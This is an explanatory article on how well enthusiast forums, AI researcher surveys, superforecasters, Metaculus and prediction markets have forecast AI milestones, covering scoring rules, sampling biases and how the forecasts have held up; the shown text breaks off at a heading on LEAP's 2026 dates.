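# How well enthusiast communities, experts and markets have forecast AI milestones

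## Who forecasts AI and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on what artificial intelligence will be able to do. A forecast may name a year for human-level AI, give a 30% chance that a system passes some exam by December, or give a range of likely scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). People have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, mostly in speeches, essays and conversation. Over roughly the last decade, online platforms and repeated surveys have collected them in large numbers, with written rules for deciding who was right. Many of the dates have now passed, so anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened.

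Most of the checkable record comes from online enthusiast communities, AI researchers and other domain experts, superforecasters, and markets.

### The four kinds of forecaster

An enthusiast community consists of people who follow AI by choice and post forecasts online without being recruited to do so. Examples are LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk; r/singularity, a Reddit forum about very rapid technological change; the readers of AI safety newsletters; and the users of the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. On a forum, accurate forecasters gain at most a reputation, and a failed prediction has few consequences because few readers go back to check. Metaculus scores its users' forecasts. According to the site, its leaderboards add up each user's scores over many questions, and its tournaments pay cash. Metaculus also publishes a community prediction for each question,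 which is the median of all users' forecasts with recent ones weighted more heavily.

Domain experts are people whom a survey team chooses for their professional knowledge. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey of this kind, which questioned 2,778 researchers in October 2023. All had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Grace and colleagues caution that the respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting skill. The respondents also had no financial reason to be accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists further weaknesses of expert surveys, including selection bias and anchoring (the tendency to give answers close to the first number seen).

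The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 to address some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Each expert receives $166.67 per monthly survey, and the most accurate can also win prizes.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in the 2010s. Others qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. LEAP pays its 60 superforecasters $83.33 per survey, half the experts' rate, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, while the median expert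 spent 44. Superforecasters and experts had both taken part earlier in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which had 169 participants.

Prediction markets let people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and sells for 30 cents, traders collectively treat the event as about 30% likely. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, and Manifold uses play money. Traders choose to take part, as enthusiasts do, but they profit directly when their forecasts are more accurate than the market price.

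These groups overlap a good deal. A published AI researcher can also forecast on Metaculus and trade on Polymarket, so one person's opinion can be counted three times. Manifold is both an enthusiast community and a market. Even in LEAP's carefully drawn sample, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with many members in the online forecasting world, compared with 14% of those invited. The definition of ties was broad and included anyone working on AI safety, and reweighting the answers to match the invitation list made no meaningful difference to the results. Forecasters also read each other's predictions. Metaculus hides the community prediction at the start of many tournament questions because users could otherwise score decently by copying it. Agreement between two groups may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

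### Calibration and directional bias

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. This is a minimum standard, and a person can meet it without knowing anything about the subject. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Metaculus yes-or-no questions that resolve yes at about 30%. A user who answered 30% on every one of them would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not show which questions were more likely to resolve yes.

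Directional bias is a tendency to err in the same direction. For dates, the measure is the average of the forecast year minus the actual year; a positive average means the forecaster expected progress too late. For probabilities, every question is first worded so that "yes" means faster progress. The measure is then the average of the forecast probability minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, and a negative average means the forecaster expected too little progress. Directional bias needs a separate check from overconfidence because a forecaster who is overconfident in both directions can have none.

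### The scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Plausible rules can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that sets a forecaster's score to the probability they gave to whatever happened. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six can raise their average score from 0.72 to 0.80 by reporting 5% instead.

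The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is proper. For a probability p and an outcome y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), it is

Brier = (p − y)²

averaged over questions. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to an AI system passing a certain exam this year. If the system passes, the score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it does not, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and random guesses, as Metaculus points out, average 0.33. The uninformative user who always says 30% would score 0.21 on a set where 30% of questions resolve yes, so beating 0.25 is a low bar.

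The logarithmic score, or log score, looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred:

Log score = −ln p(outcome)

Lower is again better in this form, though Metaculus reverses the sign. The 10% forecast scores 2.30 if the event happens and 0.11 if it does not.

| Forecast | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Log if yes | Log if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
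| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

In practice, the Brier and log scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, having forecast 1% instead of 10% barely changes the Brier score but doubles the log penalty, and a forecast of 0% makes the log penalty infinite. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). To avoid infinite penalties, Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

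Many AI forecasts concern a date or a quantity, and for these the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to a value of x or lower, y is the actual value, and the term 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 once x has reached y and 0 before that. In effect, the formula adds up the Brier scores for "will it happen by January?", "by February?" and so on. When a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the error in years. Spreading the probability over a range of dates makes the score a little worse if the central guess is right, but much better if it is wrong. Suppose one person says "the start of 2030" and another spreads the probability evenly from the start of 2025 to the start of 2035. If the event comes at the start of 2027, the first scores 3.0 and the second about 1.7. If it comes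 exactly at the start of 2030, the first scores 0 and the second 0.8.

These rules can give different answers about who did better. In an example from *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two people forecast the number of goals in a soccer match and give the same probability to the actual number. Their log scores are identical, but one of them also gave substantial probability to numbers far from the result and so has a worse CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so anyone claiming that one group beat another should name the score used.

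### Why one missed date proves little

Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If the forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is a 65% chance that at least one occurs (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a critic can then quote that forecast as a mistake. Half of all events should also arrive before a good forecaster's median date, some of them well before.

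If one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance and a rival gave it 50%, the event's occurrence favours the rival by five to one. That should shift opinion towards the rival, but it is far from enough to show that the first forecaster is generally miscalibrated, because, as Bosse and colleagues note, each question has only one outcome. It takes about 84 unrelated questions to tell whether someone's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time or only 60%. With that many, the gap reaches two standard errors, the conventional threshold for taking a difference seriously.

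A researcher can run a simulated world many times to measure how likely an event is. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests AI models as forecasters by comparing their probabilities with the results of such replays. For rare events, whose true probability averaged 1.5%, all 24 models overestimated the probability, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. In a real forecasting record, such an error could go unnoticed for years because each event happens only once.

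Brier scores have a related problem. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected score for a forecast p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Skill can shrink the first term to zero but cannot change the second, which is 0.09 for a 10% event and 0.25 for a 50% event. Everyone therefore tends to score worse on questions with more uncertain outcomes. Metaculus simulated 64 of its AI questions, assuming its crowd was perfectly calibrated. In nearly a quarter of the simulations, the crowd scored worse than 0.207, its actual score.

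### Why forty questions may count as five

That simulation also assumed that the questions resolve independently, but AI questions do not. Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that greatly improves reasoning. Within months, questions about mathematics tests, programming benchmarks, science exams and company revenue may all resolve in favor of faster progress. Failing to foresee that one method would then hurt a forecaster's score on dozens of questions.

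Statisticians have a simple formula for the damage. If every pair of questions has correlation ρ, then n questions carry about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With forty questions and a fairly modest correlation of 0.2, the answer is 4.5. With a correlation of 0.1 it is 8. Adding questions hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ: at 0.2, four hundred questions are still worth fewer than five. These correlations are illustrative, but the 84 unrelated questions needed to separate 70% from 60% are clearly out of reach for any single year of AI forecasts.

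Good and bad scores can both reflect a single judgement about the pace of AI progress. A group that correctly expected fast progress will score well on forty questions, though it may have been right only about the pace. Comparing two groups on identical questions removes differences in difficulty but doesn't solve this problem. In LEAP, where experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts tend to expect more progress, so a fast year would favour them on many questions at once and a slow year would favour the superforecasters. Questions that resolve in different years and for different reasons are much better evidence of forecasting skill.

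Correlation between questions can also reward gambling over honest forecasting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone forecasting US politics before an election in which each side has an even chance. The best way to top the ranking is to pick a winner and make every other forecast as if that guess were certain, which beats every honest competitor half the time and fails completely otherwise. The equivalent for AI questions is to make every forecast as if a boom, or a stall, were certain. Metaculus often reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, but it also divides prize money in proportion to the square of each user's total score. It describes this method as essentially proper when there are enough *independent* questions, but squaring gives users a reason to gamble when questions are correlated.

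### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same question on the same date, under the same resolution criteria (the written rules for settling the question). Most comparisons fail to meet at least one of these requirements.

Small changes in a question's wording have large effects on forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some researchers were asked how likely it was to arrive by certain years, and their answers implied an even chance within 34 years. Others were asked for the years by which its arrival would reach certain probabilities, and their answers implied an even chance within 17 years. LEAP had to drop a question on AI in school classrooms because panelists had read it in opposite ways. Another LEAP question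 asked what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a person who is sure that progress will be moderate can still expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid progress". *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this kind of criticism.

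The date of a forecast matters because later forecasters know more. Comparing a January survey with a November market price mostly measures the effect of ten months of news. On Metaculus, a forecast stands until its author changes it, and the site averages scores over the whole life of a question, so outdated forecasts still count toward the score.

Resolution criteria alone can determine a forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland discusses LEAP's question on whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The institute that awards the prize waits at least two years after a solution is published. Mostly because of this wait, Mayland gave a 2% chance for 2027. Someone else could give a 30% chance that a proof would appear by then without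 contradicting him.

### How archives mislead

The old predictions that people still see are a biased sample. If 200 people each pick a year at random from a span of twenty, about ten will pick the right one, and readers later dig up and share those ten posts. Readers also share spectacular failures, while dull, roughly correct forecasts are forgotten. The only way to avoid this bias is to start from a complete list, such as every reply in a thread or every question on a platform.

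Complete lists of questions are also biased, because somebody chose the questions. Paleka and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms favour topics that competitive forecasters find interesting, which are usually uncertain ones. This leaves out questions with obvious answers, such as whether AI will still be able to play chess next year. A set of close calls pushes everyone's Brier score towards 0.25, which may look like ignorance but is partly due to the choice of questions. Writing questions after the fact introduces a different bias, because news reports cover what happened much more than what did not.

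Timing is the most damaging problem in scoring forecasts of AI milestones. A question such as "will AI do this before 2030?" can resolve yes at any time before then, but can't resolve no until 2030. Anyone who scores the resolved questions in 2026 will see only yeses, so a forecaster who sensibly gave each one a 40% chance will appear to have underestimated AI every time. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set had resolved early in this way. They recommend scoring only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the scoring date, which excludes many of the longer-range AI questions people most want to check.

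## Predictions kept in forum archives

People were putting dates on human-level AI in essays, interviews and newsgroup posts long before forecasting platforms existed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a collection of such predictions going back to 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

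### Turning statements into dates

The 95 predictions came in many formats, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If someone gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He also accepted dates for superintelligence, or for something a little short of human ability, as dates for human-level AI. With phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the writer meant a range or a deadline. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong notes that the collection includes his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

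Armstrong's rule can create differences that the speakers did not intend. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, notes in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that the rule puts "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart. AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, then added a few missing predictions, for a total of 65. For these it recorded the last year in which each person implied that AI was still unlikely to exist (median 2033) and the first year in which they implied that it was likely (median 2037). The median under Armstrong's rule was 2030. By any of these measures, at least half of the dates still lie in the future. In the original data, gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates fell after 2100.

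### The cluster 15 to 25 years ahead

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the old joke that it is always about twenty years away. The usual explanation is that predictors choose such dates out of self-interest, because twenty years is close enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to disprove the prediction during their current careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

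By 2012, 15 of the predictions had failed. Most of them dated from before the "AI winter", a slump in the field in the 1980s and 1990s, and their waiting times were similar to those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala thought that newer predictions might therefore contain the same errors. This inference is weaker than it looks, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and every predicted date that had passed was bound to be wrong. For example, a 1965 prediction that AI was twenty years away had already failed, but the same prediction made in 2010 would not come due until 2030.

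A better test is whether the expected wait shrank over time. If people had a good idea of when AI would arrive, the wait should have fallen by about a year every year. AI Impacts found a correlation of just 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the wait it implied, so later predictors expected to wait about as long as earlier ones. The exceptions were the six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits below the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. However, most of the predictions were made less than twenty years apart, a short period in which to look for a trend.

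Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor predictions even before they looked at the data. Expert judgement tends to be good when people quickly learn whether their guesses were right, and nobody predicting human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress through steady work, which people can forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new idea, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. Many predictors, including Dani Eder in a 1994 newsgroup post, had assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain. That argument works only if AI needs no new ideas, and predictors often didn't show that this was true.

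### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, but this finding is invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not classify anyone as an expert or a non-expert. One column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that label as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

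Armstrong then sorted people into four groups by what they did and compared the groups. AI Impacts calculated median dates for similar groups, using only predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad, human-like abilities.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
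|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups' medians differ considerably, but they are based on only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups. AGI researchers expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than other AI researchers. They may have known more about the subject, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The predictions cannot show which explanation is right until more of the predicted dates have passed.

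People who volunteer a prediction in public also seem to expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts compared the public statements with seven sets of survey answers from roughly similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates, in one case by 23 years, and the rest gave roughly the same dates as the statements. Overall, the survey dates were about a decade later. One of the surveys was an informal online poll that the futurist Bruce Klein ran in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, he received 888 answers from "friends" of an unspecified kind, and about half expected AI to surpass human intelligence before 2050.

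### Do people predict AI within their own lifetime?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. *AI timeline predictions*, a LessWrong discussion, shows the rough calculation, which uses a life expectancy of 80 for everyone, or their current age if they are already older.

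If people fitted their AI predictions to their own lifespans, older people would expect shorter waits. AI Impacts tested this and found that the correlation between age and expected wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. This test doesn't require guessing when people will die.

### The LessWrong censuses

LessWrong readers have organised a voluntary census of the forum's users since 2009. Several editions asked in what year respondents expected the singularity, usually meaning a point at which AI makes technological change too fast for people to follow. In the table, the medians for 2009 and 2011 come from *2011 Survey Results*, the 2014 median from *2014 Survey Results* and the 2016 median from *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Four*.

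| Census | Respondents | Answers to this question | Median year | Middle half of answers | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | – | 2067 | – | 58 years |
| 2011 | 1,090 | – | 2080 | 2050–2150 | 69 years |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 1,195 | 2090 | 2060–2150 | 77 years |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 1,177 | 2090 | 2060–2150 | 76 years |
| 2016 | 3,083 | about 1,233 | 2080 | – | 64 years |
| 2023 | 558 | 397 | 2040 | 2033–2060 | 17 years |

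None of these median dates has arrived, so the censuses cannot yet show whether LessWrong was right, but they show how far opinion moved. About three quarters of the answers in 2014 were 2060 or later, while about three quarters in 2023 were 2060 or earlier. If the 2023 median proves correct, the 2014 median was fifty years too late, an error in the direction people seldom associate with AI enthusiasts. The earlier censuses fit neither the joke about twenty years nor the Maes-Garreau law. The median respondent in 2011 was 25 years old and would turn 80 in 2066, 14 years before the median date for the singularity.

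Some of the change may come from who answered. In 2023, 65% of respondents said they had never taken the census. One reader analysed the 2011 answers and found that people with closer ties to LessWrong gave earlier dates and were less likely to leave the question blank. The reader measured those ties by votes from other users, reading and time on the site.

The 2016 census told people to skip the singularity question if they thought a singularity too unlikely to consider, and well under half of all respondents gave a year. The median therefore describes only those who took the idea seriously enough to answer. The census also did not define the singularity, and respondents asked the organisers to add a definition next time. Joke answers ruined the averages but barely affected the medians. Removing them moved the 2013 median from 2090 to 2089. The 2011 organiser worried that an earlier question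 mentioning the year 2100 had influenced people, but changing the order of the questions made no significant difference.

The 2023 census also asked for the probability that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024. The median answer from 471 people was 60%. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so a 60% forecast has a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. On this question, respondents expected progress slightly too early.

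Another question was when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do. The median answer was 2030, and about a quarter of respondents said 2026 or earlier. Around thirty people said 2023 or earlier, and some argued that existing GPT models already met the description. The organiser conceded that, given the wording, they had a point. Because the wording could be read in different ways, two people could agree about what AI can do and still give different years.

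### Reddit threads, Hacker News and Kurzweil

On r/singularity, users post their dates for AGI and the singularity in yearly prediction threads. Most posts give no probability. Treating "AGI in 2025" as a certain forecast and counting the error in years would penalise a user who meant "2025 or a few years later". Two scorers might also disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

Votes and deletions distort the record further. Readers mostly see the replies that users voted up when the thread was new, which are not necessarily the accurate ones. Users can also delete their posts, and people with embarrassing predictions have the most reason to do so, so even a full list of the surviving replies would be a biased sample.

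Language models make it practical to grade large archives. In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used one to grade ten-year-old threads from Hacker News, a forum about technology and start-ups. A model that has information about the outcome may mistake a vague remark for foresight. It can also take a joke seriously or get the history wrong. Hindsight would be less of a problem if an older model, whose training data end before the outcome, wrote down exactly what each comment predicted. People could then check a random sample of the grades. AI threads would still be hard to grade, because a comment such as "machines will never truly think" sets no date for judging whether it was right.

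Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check because he also dates intermediate steps towards human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala recommend assessing such steps because they provide a track record long before the final date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses the predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies. Many of his predictions are correlated because they all assume that computing power will keep growing exponentially. He predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to seem human in conversation, by 2029.

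## Dates for human-level AI: researcher surveys and Metaculus

AI Impacts asked published AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This makes changes in the answers easier to interpret than changes in predictions from forum users and writers such as Kurzweil, who choose what to predict and how to phrase it.

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the 2016 survey of researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who published at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues.

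All three surveys asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Earlier surveys often used a less demanding standard than beating human workers at every task. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) asked about machines that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Other things being equal, that definition should produce earlier dates.

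Each respondent gave three year-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years when the average reached 10% and 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
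| All occupations automatable, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations automatable, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The wider sample does not explain the change, because in 2023 researchers from the two original conferences and those from the added venues gave HLMI forecasts that differed by only about three months. Grace and colleagues also ran a significance test on the half of the answers suitable for it, and estimated a drop of 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4.

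Researchers changed their minds much less about narrower tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median date moved one year earlier on average, and 11 of the dates moved later. Researchers apparently saw the new chatbots as stronger evidence about human-level AI than about most of the narrower tasks.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

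### All tasks or all occupations

Some respondents were instead asked about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. But respondents put it 77 years after HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022 and 69 years after in 2023. Each respondent answered only one of the two questions, so none had to reconcile the two dates.

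Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about full automation came after questions about automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Some people may have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. Others may have ignored the instruction to consider when automation would be feasible, and estimated when employers would adopt it instead.

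The 2023 median of 2047 also combines answers from two groups. The answers implied 2057 among people asked for probabilities and 2040 among people asked for years. Grace and colleagues weight the groups equally because they don't know which method is more accurate.

Researchers also gave an indirect forecast by estimating how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they joined it. At a constant pace, the median area would get there in 19 years, or around 2042. Most respondents thought progress had sped up during their careers, so this method probably gives dates that are too late for those areas. However, human-level performance in most areas would not amount to HLMI.

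The 2023 survey can therefore support a date as early as 2040 or as late as 2116. The wording barely changed between surveys, so the 13-year drop is much better evidence that opinions changed than the 2047 estimate is of when HLMI will arrive.

### Who answered, and where they came from

In 2016, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North American universities. The gap between the two largest national groups was similar, with medians of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. In 2023, the Asian group's date was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined, which suggests a smaller gap, although the comparison is different. Neither seniority nor number of citations made a significant difference in either survey.

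Most invited researchers did not reply, so the results could be misleading if those who did had unusual opinions. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues compared public information on 406 respondents and 399 non-respondents. The respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations (an average of 2,741 against 4,528). Neither trait predicted people's HLMI dates, so these differences probably had little effect on the median.

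A similar check in 2023 found that industry researchers, women and highly cited authors were less likely to respond. People in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Correcting for Asia's lower response rate would move the HLMI median earlier by less than a year, if the 11-year regional gap also holds among non-respondents.

These checks cover only traits the survey team could look up, and people with strong views about AI's future may still have been more likely to take part. To limit this bias, the team kept its invitations vague and, in 2023, paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so committed enthusiasts cannot have dominated the sample.

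### Milestones that AI has since reached

Nobody can score the HLMI dates yet, but the 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and AI has reached several of them. Only a few dozen people answered each question, so the medians are rough. In the table, each forecast wait starts in June 2016. A positive error means AI reached the milestone earlier than researchers expected.

| Milestone | Forecast median | Plausible date reached | Error in years |
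|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | July 2019 (Pluribus) | +0.5 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise like a typical human | Early 2024 | September 2022 (Whisper) | +1.5 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time | Mid-2022 | October 2019 (AlphaStar) | +2.6 |
| Write simple Python programs from a specification | Mid-2024 | August 2021 (Codex) | +3 |
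| Write a high-grade high-school history essay | Early 2026 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | +3 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | November 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | +24 |

People could dispute every date in the table. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, but all players started each hand with the same number of chips, unlike in a tournament. Whisper handles accents and noise well but sometimes adds words that nobody said during silences. AlphaStar has the weakest case. It ranked above 99.8% of human players, which falls short of winning half its games against the best players. It also received data from the game's software, while the milestone specifies a video of the screen.

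Under the Python milestone, the system may use only a specification and some examples, but Codex's training data included many sorting programs. GPT-3 arguably met the essay milestone in 2020, or GPT-4 did in 2023, depending on what counts as a high grade. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with a best human score of 90. The solutions had been public for months by then, but later systems leave little doubt that AI can perform at this level.

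All six errors are positive partly because the table includes only milestones that AI has reached. Researchers also gave robots an even chance of folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by early 2022, and of assembling any LEGO set by late 2024. Robots could do neither by those dates. The 2016 respondents seem to have underestimated progress in software and overestimated it in robotics, though these are only a few examples.

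Levermore (2023) avoided this selection problem by grading the whole set of narrow milestones in March 2023. By his count, researchers had expected about nine to be complete by then, and ten were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, which worsened to 0.26 when he made every forecast wait 1.5 times as long and to 0.29 when he shortened them by the same factor. The forecasts up to that point therefore had little bias towards dates that were too early or too late. Some of his verdicts were judgement calls, and he changed his mind about StarCraft after reading comments on his analysis.

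However, a flat 31% for every milestone would also have scored 0.21, although nobody knew in advance what share would come true. The score also depends on when the forecasts are graded. In March 2023, a low probability for the Putnam milestone still looked right, and the 24-year error became visible only later.

In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants within ten years, which was earlier than they had previously forecast. But of the 18 milestones that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. This is partly because the surveys asked about every milestone again, even those that AI had arguably reached, and respondents could only give future dates. A poker forecast of early 2020, for instance, had to move later.

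### Weakly general and general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI. Each resolves on the date when someone publicly announces a single system that passes a list of tests.

For "weakly general" AI, the system must

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with pronouns that take common sense to interpret
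- beat 75% of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- explore every room in the first level of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about general AI has harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges may send text, images and audio. It must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body. It has to average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each. Finally, it must solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark.

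The table shows how the community predictions have changed. The early values for weakly general AI come from The Decoder, a news site. The 2023 and 2025 values for general AI come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2026 values come from Metaculus itself.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – |
| Around 2023 | January 2026 | 2039 |
| 2025 | – | 2031 |
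| Earlier in 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Both questions were still open in mid-2026, so January 2026 was too early a date for weakly general AI. If the mid-2026 median is about right, a forecast made around 2023 would be off by a few years at most, while the early 2020 forecast would be about 23 years too late.

The 2023 miss may have more to do with the question's requirements than with AI progress. Language models have been good at school mathematics and Winograd schemas for years, but the question requires one system to pass all four tests, and somebody has to run them. The Loebner Prize no longer takes place, and AI companies have little reason to care about an old Atari game. Forecasters could have judged AI progress correctly and still underestimated how long it would take for anyone to demonstrate that one system could pass all four.

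The mid-2026 forecasts were also uncertain. The middle half of the community's distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

### LEAP's dates from 2026

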